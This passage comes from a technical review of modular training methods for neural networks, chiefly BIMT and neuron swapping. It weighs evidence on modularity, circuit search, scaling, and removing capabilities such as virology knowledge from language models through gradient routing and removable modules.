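Harder tasks reduce this concern. Khona and colleagues created a set of 84 tasks by adding versions in which the network has to estimate how long a delay lasted or produce a moving sequence of directions. Pools of disconnected neurons never got above 50% on these, even when they were about six times as large as the easier tasks required. Liu and colleagues trained a BIMT network on the 84 tasks with its hidden neurons in a line, and its clusters were again far more compact than in shuffled copies. This is their best evidence, because the network needs connections between neurons to do well on these tasks. But the clusters still come from task variance, so shared inputs could account for some of them.

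### The trade-off between accuracy and sparsity

*Growing Brains* also claims that BIMT balances performance and sparsity better than L1 does. The comparison is fairer than the one on the eight tasks in *Seeing Is Believing* because it covers a range of sparsity levels. The paper shows a frontier for each method, which is a curve of the lowest error the method reached at each level.

On the 20 tasks, with neurons on a grid, BIMT achieves a better tradeoff between error and sparsity than L1, whether sparsity is measured by the number of active neurons or the total length of active connections. Only the neuron count is a fair test, because rearranging the L1 network's neurons would reduce its total connection length without changing its error.

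With neurons in a line, BIMT's frontier is only similar to L1's, both on the 20 tasks and on the 84 harder ones. The abstract of *Growing Brains in Recurrent Neural Networks for Multiple Cognitive Tasks* (Liu, Khona and colleagues) claims "superior performance" without this qualification. The results better support the appendix's more modest claim about the 84 tasks, that networks can be anatomically modular without sacrificing performance or sparsity.

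Khona and colleagues likewise found that keeping connections short added little benefit beyond keeping them sparse. After 10,000 training steps on the 84 tasks, their best network with only local connections scored 0.815, compared with 0.71 for a fully connected network of the same size and 0.73 for the best of four networks trained with L1. But when they chose the allowed connections at random, with the same number per neuron, the networks usually did almost as well. Most of the benefit seems to come from fixing a sparse set of connections in advance, regardless of their length.

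### Swapping after training

*KAN 2.0* (2024) comes closest to providing the missing control. It tests the swaps that Liu's pykan library makes after training, when they can reveal structure but can't cause it.

The library is mainly for Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, or KANs. Each connection in a KAN has its own trainable curve instead of a single weight, and the neurons mostly add up what they receive. For example, one neuron is enough to find the majority of three bits. It adds them up, and the curve on its outgoing connection turns a total of 0 or 1 into 0 and a total of 2 or 3 into 1. A person can interpret a small KAN by looking at its curves.

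In the first of two test tasks, which is separable, the network receives ten bits in five pairs and has to determine whether the bits in each pair differ. In the second, it receives nine bits in three groups of three and has to find the majority within each group, then the majority of the three results.

On the first task, swapping neurons revealed modules in both the KAN and the perceptron, though the KAN's were simpler. On the second task, the KAN's modules were already visible before swapping, and swapping only made the drawing tidier. The perceptron's first layer gave some hint of which inputs belonged together, but the network's overall structure was unclear with or without swapping.

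A perceptron could in principle have had a modular solution to the majority task. If its activation function is zero for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged, it can compute the majority of three bits with total s as

max(0, s − 1) − max(0, s − 2)

which takes two neurons per group. Either training didn't find this kind of solution or the swaps got stuck before revealing it. Training the same perceptron with BIMT would show whether a length penalty helps, but *KAN 2.0* doesn't include that comparison.

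So swapping neurons after training can be enough to show the modules on a separable task. This makes it more plausible that a rearranged L1 network would also have compact clusters on the cognitive tasks, but it isn't direct evidence. *KAN 2.0* judges the results by eye, and it defines anatomical modularity as a tendency for nearby neurons to have stronger connections, without reference to their function. Shortening the wiring will produce some of this modularity in almost any network with uneven weights.

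### Letting the neurons move

*Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* compares networks with and without a penalty on distance. The neurons move during training and communicate in brief pulses, which take longer to arrive the further they travel. Moving a neuron therefore changes what the network computes, so distance can be useful even when it is penalized.

The networks had 128 hidden neurons and learned to recognize spoken digits. Some were trained with an L1 penalty and others with a length-weighted penalty, using 20 random seeds for each setting. As the penalty grew stronger, modularity kept rising in the length-weighted networks but stopped rising after a peak in the L1 networks. However, the clustering coefficient, which reflects how often a neuron's partners also connect to each other, was higher in the L1 networks, so which penalty makes a network more "clustered" depends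 on the measure.

A neuron's position in these networks was related to its function, at least as measured by the inputs it responded to. Inputs for similar sound frequencies connected to similar places, and a regression could predict a neuron's position from its 700 input weights. But a regression with 700 predictors and only 128 neurons could also fit random positions closely, so this result is convincing only if it holds for neurons left out of the fit. The abstract of *Space as Time* says that functional specialization matched the spatial clusters, but its discussion says that the precise roles of nearby neurons "remain unclear". *Space as Time* suggests trying tasks with several parts, where these roles would be easier to identify.

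In the networks of Erb and colleagues, each weight is the inverse of a distance, so strong connections are short by definition, and their shortness doesn't show whether neurons with the same function end up together. Erb and colleagues tested accuracy and pruning instead. On handwritten digits, a network with 2,048 hidden neurons got 92.2% right. An ordinary network of the same width got 97.5%, and one with only 14 hidden neurons, but about as many trainable numbers as the distance-based network, got 94.3%. Tying the weights to geometry this tightly clearly limited what the network could learn.

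### Separate functions without a wiring cost

Functional groups form without a penalty on long connections, even in large language models, so their existence alone doesn't show that length plays a role. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains for which the human brain uses largely different networks: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

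For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying the change in its activity between the two prompts by how sensitive the answer was to that activity. Then they compared the most important 0.1% of neurons across tasks. The overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains.

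They also ablated these neurons by replacing their activity with the values from the other prompt, and tested the model on the remaining tasks. The table gives the average drop in accuracy.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Other tasks in that domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
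| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is close to a double dissociation between each pair of domains, though a weaker one for social reasoning. The separation is incomplete, because even tasks in different domains share many more neurons than expected by chance. Two random sets, each containing 0.1% of a model's neurons, would overlap by about 0.1% or less.

The neurons in these models have no positions, and the training loss penalizes neither long connections nor the number of active neurons. Han and colleagues suggest that separate groups form because they keep different computations from interfering with one another, both while the model processes a text and while it learns. GPT-2, an older model that couldn't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the finer groups depend on the ability to do the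 tasks. But the study measured which neurons matter for which tasks, and didn't measure whether the neurons in each group are densely connected to one another, so rearranging these models' neurons to shorten their connections might not bring the groups together.

In some networks, no arrangement of neurons could show the functional modules. Saha and colleagues used 11 tasks from the same family as those in *Growing Brains*. In networks with one activation function, 74% of the neurons specialized in one of two compared tasks, and assigning each neuron to a task was enough for a double dissociation. In the networks whose functions separated only along combinations of neurons, 30% specialized, and even an optimized search for a better assignment gave a dissociation score of only 0.08. A swap moves whole neurons, so it can't separate two functions that share neurons. L1 may help by favoring solutions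 that use few neurons for each function, but this effect wouldn't depend on the neurons' positions.

### Separate wiring without separate functions

Structural modules can also fail to specialize. The two-block networks of Béna and Goodman specialized only weakly until the connections between blocks were extremely sparse. In further experiments, specialization also required independent subtasks, among other conditions. When the two digits were often the same, recognizing one revealed much about the other, and the blocks stopped dividing the work.

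Specialization also depended on how many neurons each block had. When both blocks saw both digits, they specialized mainly if each was too small to recognize two digits by itself. Specialization changed within a single trial too. It fell as soon as the blocks exchanged a lot of information, and when the images were noisy, it kept falling as they continued to communicate.

BIMT should favor specialization in this respect, because it leaves few neurons and connections. But a plain L1 penalty also makes connections scarce, so scarcity isn't evidence that length matters. An earlier version of the paper by Béna and Goodman concludes that designers who want separate functions should either make the connections between modules extremely sparse or, perhaps better, encourage specialization in some other way. The published version cites BIMT as one of two methods that needed an additional technique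 before penalizing connections produced modules. For BIMT, that technique is presumably the swaps.

### What "co-emergence" means

In its weakest sense, "co-emergence" means that a trained BIMT network has functional clusters and that the neurons in each cluster are closer together than expected by chance. Liu and colleagues have shown this on a grid and on a line, for both easy and hard tasks. They haven't shown that the network needs these clusters, because they identified them from activity and didn't ablate them.

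The word also suggests that the two properties develop together, which the layout measurements can't show because they come from finished networks. Calculating task variance and the layout measures every few hundred training steps would show which develops first. If the functional clusters exist before the swaps begin to group their neurons, BIMT is mostly sorting neurons that would have specialized anyway. If the clusters sharpen only after their neurons become neighbors, and sharpen less in an L1 network with as many active neurons, the length penalty is probably helping to create the functions as well as the layout.

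## Whether the structure survives new seeds, larger networks and circuit search

If the modules in a BIMT network reflect the structure of its task, training the network again should produce the same modules. Liu, Gan and Tegmark tested this for modular addition in an appendix to *Seeing Is Believing* and got mixed results.

### Tiny changes at the start

One experiment added a little random noise to a single set of random starting weights before the usual training. Even the smallest noise, with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶, made the connections between the second hidden layer and the outputs quite different, although the modules mostly stayed in the same positions. With entirely new random seeds, the number of modules changed too, though it was usually odd and the networks still looked like trees.

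The authors suspect that training has many branching points, where a small difference determines which solution the network moves toward. Noise of 10⁻⁶ is not far above the rounding error of single-precision numbers, which is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of a weight's size, and rounding errors build up over 20,000 steps. Running the same program on a different computer might therefore change the final network.

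The swaps could be one source of branching. BIMT makes whichever swap lowers the connection penalty the most, so when two swaps are almost equally good, a tiny difference in the weights determines which one it makes. The neuron then ends up in a different place, which changes how strongly BIMT penalizes each of its connections. But gradient descent can also amplify small differences without any swaps. Repeating the noise experiment with plain L1 would show how much of the sensitivity comes from BIMT.

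The amount of modularity varies less across seeds than the modules themselves. For modular addition, Newman's Q was 0.535 ± 0.027 over five seeds, a spread of about 5%. A new BIMT network will probably be about as modular as the last one, but an explanation of the old modules may not fit the new ones.

That matters little to someone who only wants to understand one particular network, but much more to a scientist who uses BIMT to learn about an unknown formula, because only features that recur across runs are likely to come from the formula.

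### Which differences are superficial

When Reviewer 3 raised this problem, the authors replied that the field first needs a theory of which networks are equivalent. Part of that theory is easy to work out for modular addition.

Multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant m, modulo 59, keeps all the sums correct, because ma + mb = m(a + b). The network receives the numbers only as arbitrary symbols, so this relabeling leaves its task unchanged but changes the frequency of every circle in its embedding. With m = 2, for example, the frequencies 1, 4 and 16 correspond to 2, 8 and 27 (because 32 and 27 describe the same circle in opposite directions). There are 3,654 ways to choose three of the 29 frequencies, but only 126 if choices related by such a relabeling count as the same. Two networks with different frequencies may therefore have the same solution, but a network with three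 circles and one with five do not.

One could test the authors' reply by training, say, 50 networks and using a Fourier transform to find the frequencies in each. If most of the networks fell into a few of these groups, much of the variation between seeds would be superficial.

A more direct test would be to run the original network and a noisy copy on all 3,481 pairs of numbers, then match each active neuron in one with the neuron in the other whose activity correlates with it most strongly. If nearly all the matches were close to perfect, the changed wiring would be mostly a reordering of neurons. Poor matches would mean the two networks reach their answers differently.

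A different number of modules doesn't by itself show that the modules are accidents of sparsity. The ordinary transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied used different numbers of frequencies, but they all used the same circuit.

### Searching for circuits automatically

Nainani asked whether BIMT helps a program find circuits, which is a better test than whether it helps a person see them. The test used handwritten digits and one network trained with each of the five methods that *Seeing Is Believing* had compared on a formula.

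The program used activation patching, which copies a neuron's activity from one run of a network into another to see how much that neuron matters. To look for a circuit that detects circles, it worked as follows:

1. Run the network on an 8, which contains closed loops, and record the activity of every neuron.
2. Run it on a 3, which looks similar but has no closed loops.
3. Run it on the 3 again, but replace one neuron's activity with its value from the 8, and let the later layers respond.
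4. Measure how far the ten output scores, called logits, still are from those for the 8.
5. Repeat this for every neuron, and keep the neurons in each layer that bring the scores closest.

Pairs of 6s and 5s served the same purpose. For straight lines, the pairs included 4s and 9s. In the results table, the logit difference measures how far the circuit's outputs are from the whole network's, so lower is better. Sparsity is the share of connections missing from the circuit, and the ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

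| Circuit | Training | Logit difference | Discovery time (seconds) | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 95.40 ± 0.15 | 86.4% |
| Circles | L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 94.34 ± 0.11 | 95.5% |
| Circles | L1 and swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 94.85 ± 0.11 | 96.3% |
| Circles | L1 and length | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 94.32 ± 0.33 | 98.2% |
| Circles | BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 93.76 ± 0.22 | 98.6% |
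| Lines | No penalty | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 86.53 ± 0.10 | 86.4% |
| Lines | L1 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 86.07 ± 0.21 | 95.6% |
| Lines | L1 and swaps | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 86.89 ± 0.32 | 95.8% |
| Lines | L1 and length | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 86.48 ± 1.01 | 98.1% |
| Lines | BIMT | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 84.53 ± 0.08 | 98.4% |

BIMT has the best average on every measure for both circuits. Nainani concludes that it outperforms the other methods in circuit quality, discovery time and sparsity, but only the difference in sparsity is clearly larger than the noise.

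The confidence intervals understate the uncertainty because they come from 50 random samples of 500 images each, with only one trained network per method. They measure variation due to the choice of images but leave out variation between random seeds.

Comparing L1 with L1 plus swaps gives a rough idea of how much results vary between training runs. Since swaps only relabel the neurons of an L1 network, these are almost two runs of the same method. Their logit differences are 0.39 apart on circles and 0.31 apart on lines, in opposite directions. BIMT's lead over plain L1 is 1.07 on circles, well above this noise, but only 0.05 on lines. Its lead over L1 with length weighting on circles is 0.52, not much more than the noise. BIMT may find better circuits for circles, but one training run per method is not enough to be sure.

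The logit difference also depends on the size of a network's output scores, which a penalty on weights can shrink. Accuracy avoids this problem. The circle circuit from the BIMT network classified 97.04% of the 3s and 8s correctly, and the one from the L1 network classified 96.08% correctly.

BIMT sped up the search only slightly, taking 0.6% less time than plain L1 on circles and 1.8% less on lines. Nainani attributes the speedup to sparsity, which leaves less to search. But the program as described tries every neuron in turn, and all five networks have the same number of neurons, so sparsity shouldn't reduce the number of trials. Differences of 1% or 2% are probably due to timing or implementation, since a difference of that size also appears when the trained networks are simply run. The BIMT network took 65.77 seconds to classify 500,000 images and the L1 network took 64.65, or 1.7% less,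 although a forward pass needs essentially the same multiplications in both.

BIMT's circuits are sparser than L1's because of the length-weighted penalty. On circles, BIMT's circuit keeps 1.4% of the connections and L1's keeps 4.5%. Length weighting without swaps lowers the share to 1.8%. But Nainani notes that the BIMT network was sparser to begin with, so its circuits would be sparser too. On the layout for images, BIMT's average penalty would have been nearly four times as strong as L1's if the L1 network used the same λ with A set to zero.

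It is also uncertain what the two circuits detect. The program always returns the neurons that best turn a 3 into an 8, whether or not they respond to circles. One could check whether the same neurons respond to the loops in 0s and 9s, which played no part in that search. Comparing 4s with 9s is a questionable way to find neurons that detect lines, because both digits usually contain a straight stroke and the clearest difference between them is the closed loop in the 9. To support a claim about modules, the study would also have to report whether each circuit lies within one module and whether the two circuits share neurons.

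### The cost of swapping

Swapping neurons caused most of BIMT's extra memory use, though Nainani had expected the increase to come from storing the neurons' positions. Networks trained with swaps used almost 1.5 times as much memory as those trained without them, and took much longer to train.

In principle, swapping takes little compute even in wide layers. With 10,000 neurons in every layer and k = 30, one round considers 300,000 trades per layer. Evaluating each trade with the single-trade formula takes about 20,000 terms, one for every neuron in the layers above and below, so a round takes about 6 billion terms per layer. Training takes roughly six operations per weight and example, so one step with 1,000 examples takes about 600 billion operations for the 100 million weights between two such layers. A round of swaps would add a small fraction of this, and only once every 200 steps.

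Finding a good layout is the harder problem. With k = 30, the algorithm searches for better positions for only 0.3% of the neurons in such a layer each round, and it may pick the same high-scoring neurons repeatedly. A larger k would help, but swapping neurons one layer at a time could still get stuck in a poor layout.

### What gets harder in larger networks

All the experiments in *Seeing Is Believing* run on a laptop processor, usually within minutes and at most in two hours. The largest network trained with the original method is the one for digits. The transformer has two layers and a 32-dimensional residual stream, and the recurrent version has 400 hidden neurons. The paper says it is unclear whether BIMT works on larger problems and suggests fine-tuning a large language model with it.

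LayerNorm would be the first obstacle to fine-tuning an existing language model. Removing it from a small transformer before training did no harm, but an existing model's weights depend on it. Removing it would change the inputs to every later layer, so the model would have to relearn much of what it learned in training. The shared residual stream would also make fine-tuning harder, because one ordering of its numbers has to suit dozens of layers instead of two.

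Larger networks also have too many connections for people to pick out modules in a drawing. If only one in 1,000 weights remained between two layers of 10,000 neurons, there would still be 100,000 lines to draw. A program would have to identify the modules, but Soligo and colleagues found that the usual one, the Louvain algorithm, does this badly. It looks for the division with the highest Q, and it split what looked like single modules into pieces, partly because each input connects to so many neurons.

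To solve this, they merged neighboring groups as long as this improved a combined score. The score is higher when groups have few outside connections and match the groups of neurons that are active together. Merging raised the first measure by 16.8% and the second by 33.7%. Some of this gain is automatic, since mergers are chosen to raise the score, but the modified algorithm also recovered whole modules where the standard one had split them. The networks had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, so a person could still check the results by eye.

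### Few neurons with many meanings

Nainani's most serious concern is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in a picture or the language of a text.

For example, two neurons can represent three features if the features' directions in the plane of the neurons' activity are 120 degrees apart. When only the second feature is present, reading out the first gives cos 120° = −0.5 instead of 0, and an activation function that sets negative numbers to zero removes this error. The scheme works well as long as the features rarely occur together. But each neuron responds to several features, so its activity has no single meaning.

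A method that removes neurons could force more features to share the remaining ones. The penalty partly counteracts this. Three features with one neuron each need three incoming and three outgoing weights of size 1, for a total L1 penalty of 6. The two-neuron scheme totals about 7.5, so the penalty is lower with separate neurons if a third is available.

Two features can also share a neuron without extra penalty if the neuron can be negative. It can represent one feature with +1 and the other with −1, which takes the same total weight as two separate neurons. Something like this happens in BIMT's network for permutations, where several embedding neurons are positive on one set of permutations and negative on another.

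Features within one module can share neurons with little effect on an explanation of what the module does as a whole. But if a neuron serves features from two different subtasks, no division of the neurons can separate those subtasks. The small BIMT tasks have few features, so results on them are weak evidence about whether this would happen in a language model, which has to represent many more.

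### Later work with neuron positions

As of late 2026, no published study seems to have used the length-weighted penalty and swaps together on a language model, or on any network much larger than the original ones. The clearest later use of both is by Soligo and colleagues, on small networks.

Other researchers have kept only part of the method. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* uses a length-weighted penalty but lets gradient descent move the neurons. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) compares eleven versions of a recurrent network, some of which penalize distance using the positions of real neurons. Swapping neurons in those versions would defeat the purpose, because their positions are part of the biological data.

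*TopoLM* (2024) gives positions to the neurons of a language model with 12 transformer blocks of 16 attention heads each. Its loss rewards neighboring neurons for responding alike, as an easily computed substitute for short wiring. This shows that a transformer of that size can be trained with a spatial loss, but it isn't evidence for BIMT's penalty, which depends on weights rather than activity. Clusters of similar neurons are also largely expected when the loss directly rewards similarity between neighbors.

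### Fixed groups instead of distances

The best evidence on modular training in larger models comes from a method that doesn't place neurons in space. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) assign neurons to groups before training and penalize connections between groups. They usually split the neurons arbitrarily into four groups of equal size. Permutation symmetry makes an arbitrary split reasonable for a new network, because no neuron has a role yet.

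Their measure, clusterability, is the share of squared weight that lies inside the groups:

C = Σ (w² inside groups) / Σ (w² of all connections)

With four equal groups and randomly arranged weights, C is about 0.25. Training minimizes the prediction loss minus λC. This penalty needs no distances or swaps. Unlike Q, C changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can increase it directly.

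Without this penalty, the networks had little of this structure. In a network trained on small color photographs, a clustering algorithm could find two groups with a C of only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters, had a C of 0.24 for four groups, slightly below chance. After two rounds of fine-tuning with the penalty, its C was 0.97.

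A C of 0.97 can leave many small weights between groups, because squaring the weights makes small ones count for little. With four groups, there are three times as many possible connections between groups as within them. If all the weights within groups had one size and all those between groups another, a C of 0.97 would leave about a quarter of the total absolute weight between groups. The penalty also applies to each weight matrix separately, so groups in different layers need not line up, and other parts of the model can mix the groups' outputs.

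A one-layer transformer trained on modular addition reached complete separation in every component and still solved the task. Its embedding had nearly the same pattern of frequencies as those of ordinary networks, which suggests that it learned the same circuit. The modular structure made this circuit easier to search.

Smaller circuits were the main benefit. For the photographs, a program removed connections one by one to find the smallest part of the network that could recognize each class. The circuits in the ordinary network had 61.25% more parameters on average, so those in the modular one were about 38% smaller. Golechha and colleagues argue that deleted connections alone can't explain this, because the penalty affects only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters. They appear to have counted the connections within groups instead of the penalized ones between groups. A 64 × 64 table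 of weights with four equal groups has 1,024 connections within groups and 3,072 between them. Their argument still holds, because 3,072 is only 1.1% of the parameters.

The groups did not specialize more than those in ordinary networks. In the modular network for photographs, one group was enough to recognize trucks, and the network failed on trucks without it. But when the researchers divided an ordinary network into groups, those groups also specialized in particular classes. On chemistry questions, the groups in Gemma-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, hardly specialized with or without the penalty, and the modular version performed worse. For about 80% of the test samples in the modular GPT-2, no single group could make the correct prediction by itself. Another GPT-2 result is hard to use because the main text and the appendix give opposite interpretations of the same plot.

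In an earlier version of this work, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) reported that the groups learned different, disjoint and smaller circuits for the classes of photographs. They withdrew the paper in July 2025, explaining that some of their interpretations were incorrect and that the techniques "did not scale well". The later paper still reported smaller circuits, but its comparison with ordinary networks removed the evidence that modular training had made the groups specialize.

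These results show that a language model's wiring can be strongly separated into groups without its functions being divided the same way, so a high modularity score would not be enough to make a large BIMT network interpretable. BIMT may not fail in the same way, since its groups form during training instead of being fixed in advance.

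## Whether a module can be cut out to remove a capability

The most direct practical use for a module would be editing the model. If one group of neurons held all of a language model's knowledge about growing dangerous viruses and nothing else, the developer could delete that group before release and keep the rest. This requires groups with separate functions as well as separate wiring. The groups in Golechha and colleagues' language models had almost separate wiring but didn't specialize, so deleting one would probably have damaged many abilities at once.

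A clean removal has to meet four conditions:

1. The module is necessary, so the network can't do the task without it.
2. Other capabilities don't need the module.
3. No other part of the network holds a backup.
4. Relearning isn't cheap. Bringing the capability back should take about as much training as teaching it to a network that never had it.

Ablation tests only the first two conditions. A network can fail a task right after a deletion even though most of the relevant knowledge is still there. For example, the deleted neurons may only have passed a stored fact on to the output, in which case a little training can build a new route to it. Fine-tuning the network after the deletion therefore tests the last two conditions.

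### Modules that steer along one axis

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle came closest to testing this with a BIMT-style network. They trained small networks to steer an agent through grid worlds, used a program to divide the networks into modules, and then disabled the modules one at a time. Written out, the logarithmic penalty of Soligo and colleagues is

λ Σ ln(1 + (d − 0.95)·|w|)

where d is the straight-line distance between two neurons. (The published formula for d adds the heights of the two layers, but it has to subtract them to give the stated range of 1 to √2.) On the longest connections, the logarithm reduces the pull toward zero on a weight of 5 to about 30% of the pull on a weight near zero.

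In the first environment, the agent must reach the correct one of two keys on a 4 × 4 grid. In the second, it must reach a goal on another 4 × 4 grid while avoiding three moving obstacles. The third is a version of the obstacle task on a 3 × 3 × 2 grid. The network receives the positions of the objects relative to the agent and chooses a move along one axis. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the target and nothing if it hits an obstacle, reaches the wrong key or uses up its 100 moves.

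Under a strong penalty, the networks divided into one module per axis. The researchers disabled a module by replacing all its parameters with −50, then ran 10,000 episodes and counted the agent's moves.

| Network | Success rate before | Moves the module controls | Share of all moves, before and after | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D obstacles | 77% | forward, backward | 36.1%, 6.3% | 40% |
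| 3D obstacles | 77% | left, right | 42.6%, 6.2% | 45% |
| 3D obstacles | 77% | up, down | 21.3%, 6.0% | 53% |
| Keys, strong penalty | 94% | up, down | 51.0%, 2.4% | 35% |
| Keys, strong penalty | 94% | left, right | 49.0%, 3.0% | 39% |
| Keys, weak penalty | 99% | up, down | 50.1%, 4.8% | 40% |
| Keys, weak penalty | 99% | left, right | 49.9%, 28.0% | 16% |

The first condition holds well in the two networks with clearly separate modules, since disabling a module removed most of the moves along its axis. Part of this effect probably arises because the modules include the output neurons for their moves, and setting parameters there to large negative values tends to lower those moves' scores. Setting the parameters to zero, as in an ordinary ablation, would be a more neutral test.

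The evidence on the second condition is weaker. Soligo and colleagues argue from the share of moves that ended in failure, which did not rise, that the remaining modules kept working in the obstacle tasks, but this share fell mainly because episodes became much longer. Disabling the forward and backward module in the 3D network lengthened the average episode from about 2.6 moves to 25, according to the published move counts. Failures per move dropped from 8.9% to 2.4%, while the share of episodes that failed rose from 23% to 60%.

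Many of those failures would have happened even if the other modules were undamaged, because an agent that can't move forward or backward can't reach most goals. On a 4 × 4 grid, only 3 of the 15 other squares are in the agent's row, so an agent that moves only sideways can reach the key in a fifth of episodes if both start on random squares. The agent with the strong penalty did better than that, helped by the few vertical moves it still made. With the weak penalty, disabling the left and right module reduced success to 16%, so the damage probably spread beyond one axis. A direct test would place the goal in line with the agent, so that reaching it doesn't require the disabled moves.

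The researchers also reversed the sign of every parameter in a module, which made the agent move the wrong way instead of stopping its moves. In the 3D network, this lowered success by 73% on average, compared with about 40% for disabling a module. The paper gives the second figure as 36%, but its table implies 40%. The researchers didn't test whether the networks had backups or how quickly they could relearn the lost moves.

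### How much the environment supplied

The environment already largely separated the two functions. The network receives horizontal and vertical positions as separate numbers and has separate outputs for horizontal and vertical moves. If the target is to the right, moving right is useful whatever the vertical distance, so the task is close to two independent problems. This probably explains why training with different random seeds produced nearly the same modules.

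One exception is the input that identifies the correct key, which both modules in the key task kept using because neither can work without it. In the obstacle tasks, an obstacle blocks the next move only if it matches in every coordinate, so modules that each process one axis can't detect a blocked move. As the penalty grew, these networks relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles'. By the time modules emerged, success had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks but by only 0.8% in the key task. The penalty seems to have produced separate modules partly by sacrificing performance on the part of the task that needed both axes.

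Soligo and colleagues also trained a network to play Pong, in which the paddle moves along a single axis, and the network formed a single module. A perfect score took as few as 37 parameters, compared with 435 in the ordinary network. The sparse wiring also revealed that the network relied on the opponent's position, a flaw because that position predicts where the ball is only while the opponent follows the ball. The researchers fixed this by removing the opponent's position from the input and training new networks, without cutting out any weights.

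One comparison suggests that length does influence function. The researchers trained versions without length weighting or without swaps and compared them at equal success rates. With length weighting, groups based on the wiring more closely matched groups based on the neurons' activity, and this advantage grew with the strength of the penalty. Extra sparsity can't explain it, because length weighting alone made the networks less sparse at the same success rate. Swaps made up for that loss of sparsity but did not improve the match. However, the researchers published interventions for only three networks, all trained with the full method, so it is unknown whether modules in an L1 network would be harder to cut out.

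### Cutting BIMT's own networks

Among the networks in *Seeing Is Believing*, the one for the independence task comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Its two halves are separate, so the half that computes y₂ could be removed without affecting the other. The remaining half can't contain a backup for y₂ because it receives neither x₁ nor x₃, and teaching the network y₂ again would require training new weights almost from scratch. But a network for two unrelated formulas is an easy case, since a developer could have trained a separate network for each.

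The feature-sharing network fails the second condition because all three outputs use x₁². The modular addition network has only one capability, which its modules produce together, so cutting one out breaks that capability without isolating a separate one.

### Deciding in advance where knowledge goes

Other researchers choose a part of the network before training and steer the unwanted knowledge into it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) does this by controlling which weights each training example can change. Normally an example can adjust any weight, but gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, depending on the example's label, without changing how the network calculates its answer.

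Their first demonstration was a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half, with an L1 penalty on the numbers to encourage specialization. To check whether the second half held a backup of the information about 0 to 4, they trained a new decoder on that half alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This tests the third condition more strictly than an ablation would, because the new decoder could have learned to use any remaining information.

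Removing knowledge from a language model was harder. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.687 on biology text and by 1.939 on general text, so deletion alone was not selective. After 32 steps of repair training on general text, followed by retraining on two biology examples, the loss on biology text was still 0.182 higher than at the start, while the loss on general text was only 0.032 higher.

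The effect extended beyond the labeled words. The loss on biology text stayed almost as high when the researchers left those 20 words out of the calculation. They call this absorption. They suggest that once the chosen neurons become useful for a topic, the model also uses them on related text without labels, which makes other neurons less likely to learn the same thing.

### Removal from language models

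In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a variant called selective gradient masking. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden neurons in each block of a transformer for biology. When the model trained on a biology article, only the reserved weights could change. On some of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them, and on the rest they trained it normally.

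This 254-million-parameter model was trained on English Wikipedia, and its reserved weights were then set to zero. At any given level of general performance, it was worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles. This is possible because articles on other subjects also contain biology, and absorption seems to have drawn some of it into the reserved weights. The method also slowed learning by as much as wasting about 5% of the training compute would.

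Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on an equal mix of biology and other text until they were as good at biology as an ordinary model.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover biology |
|---|---|
| RMU, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity on biology text | 50 |
| Training without biology articles | 325 |
| Training without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 350 |
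| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

By this measure, masking meets the fourth condition about as well as never training on the articles does. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) mostly hides knowledge that is still in the weights.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several removable modules in one model, with sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing one gave roughly the same result as training a separate model without that subject. Measured against an ordinary model of the same size, the performance gap between removed and retained subjects widened with scale, but Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. They describe the work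 as preliminary, and Anthropic has not applied it to its production models.

The modules are most useful when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues measured the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same performance on a removed subject, so lower is better. When half of the training data had no labels, this fraction was 0.60 with removable modules and 0.85 with filtering, because filtering can't exclude text that nobody has labeled.

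All these models had to be trained from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) moved knowledge within models of 26 to 35 billion parameters that were already trained. These models contain "experts", blocks of neurons that a router switches on for particular words. The researchers added new experts, trained them on the hazardous text, and taught the router to send such text to them. Deleting the new experts from Qwen3.5 lowered its score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 80.8% to 32.4% (guessing gives 25%). Its score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell from 80.1% to 77.2%.

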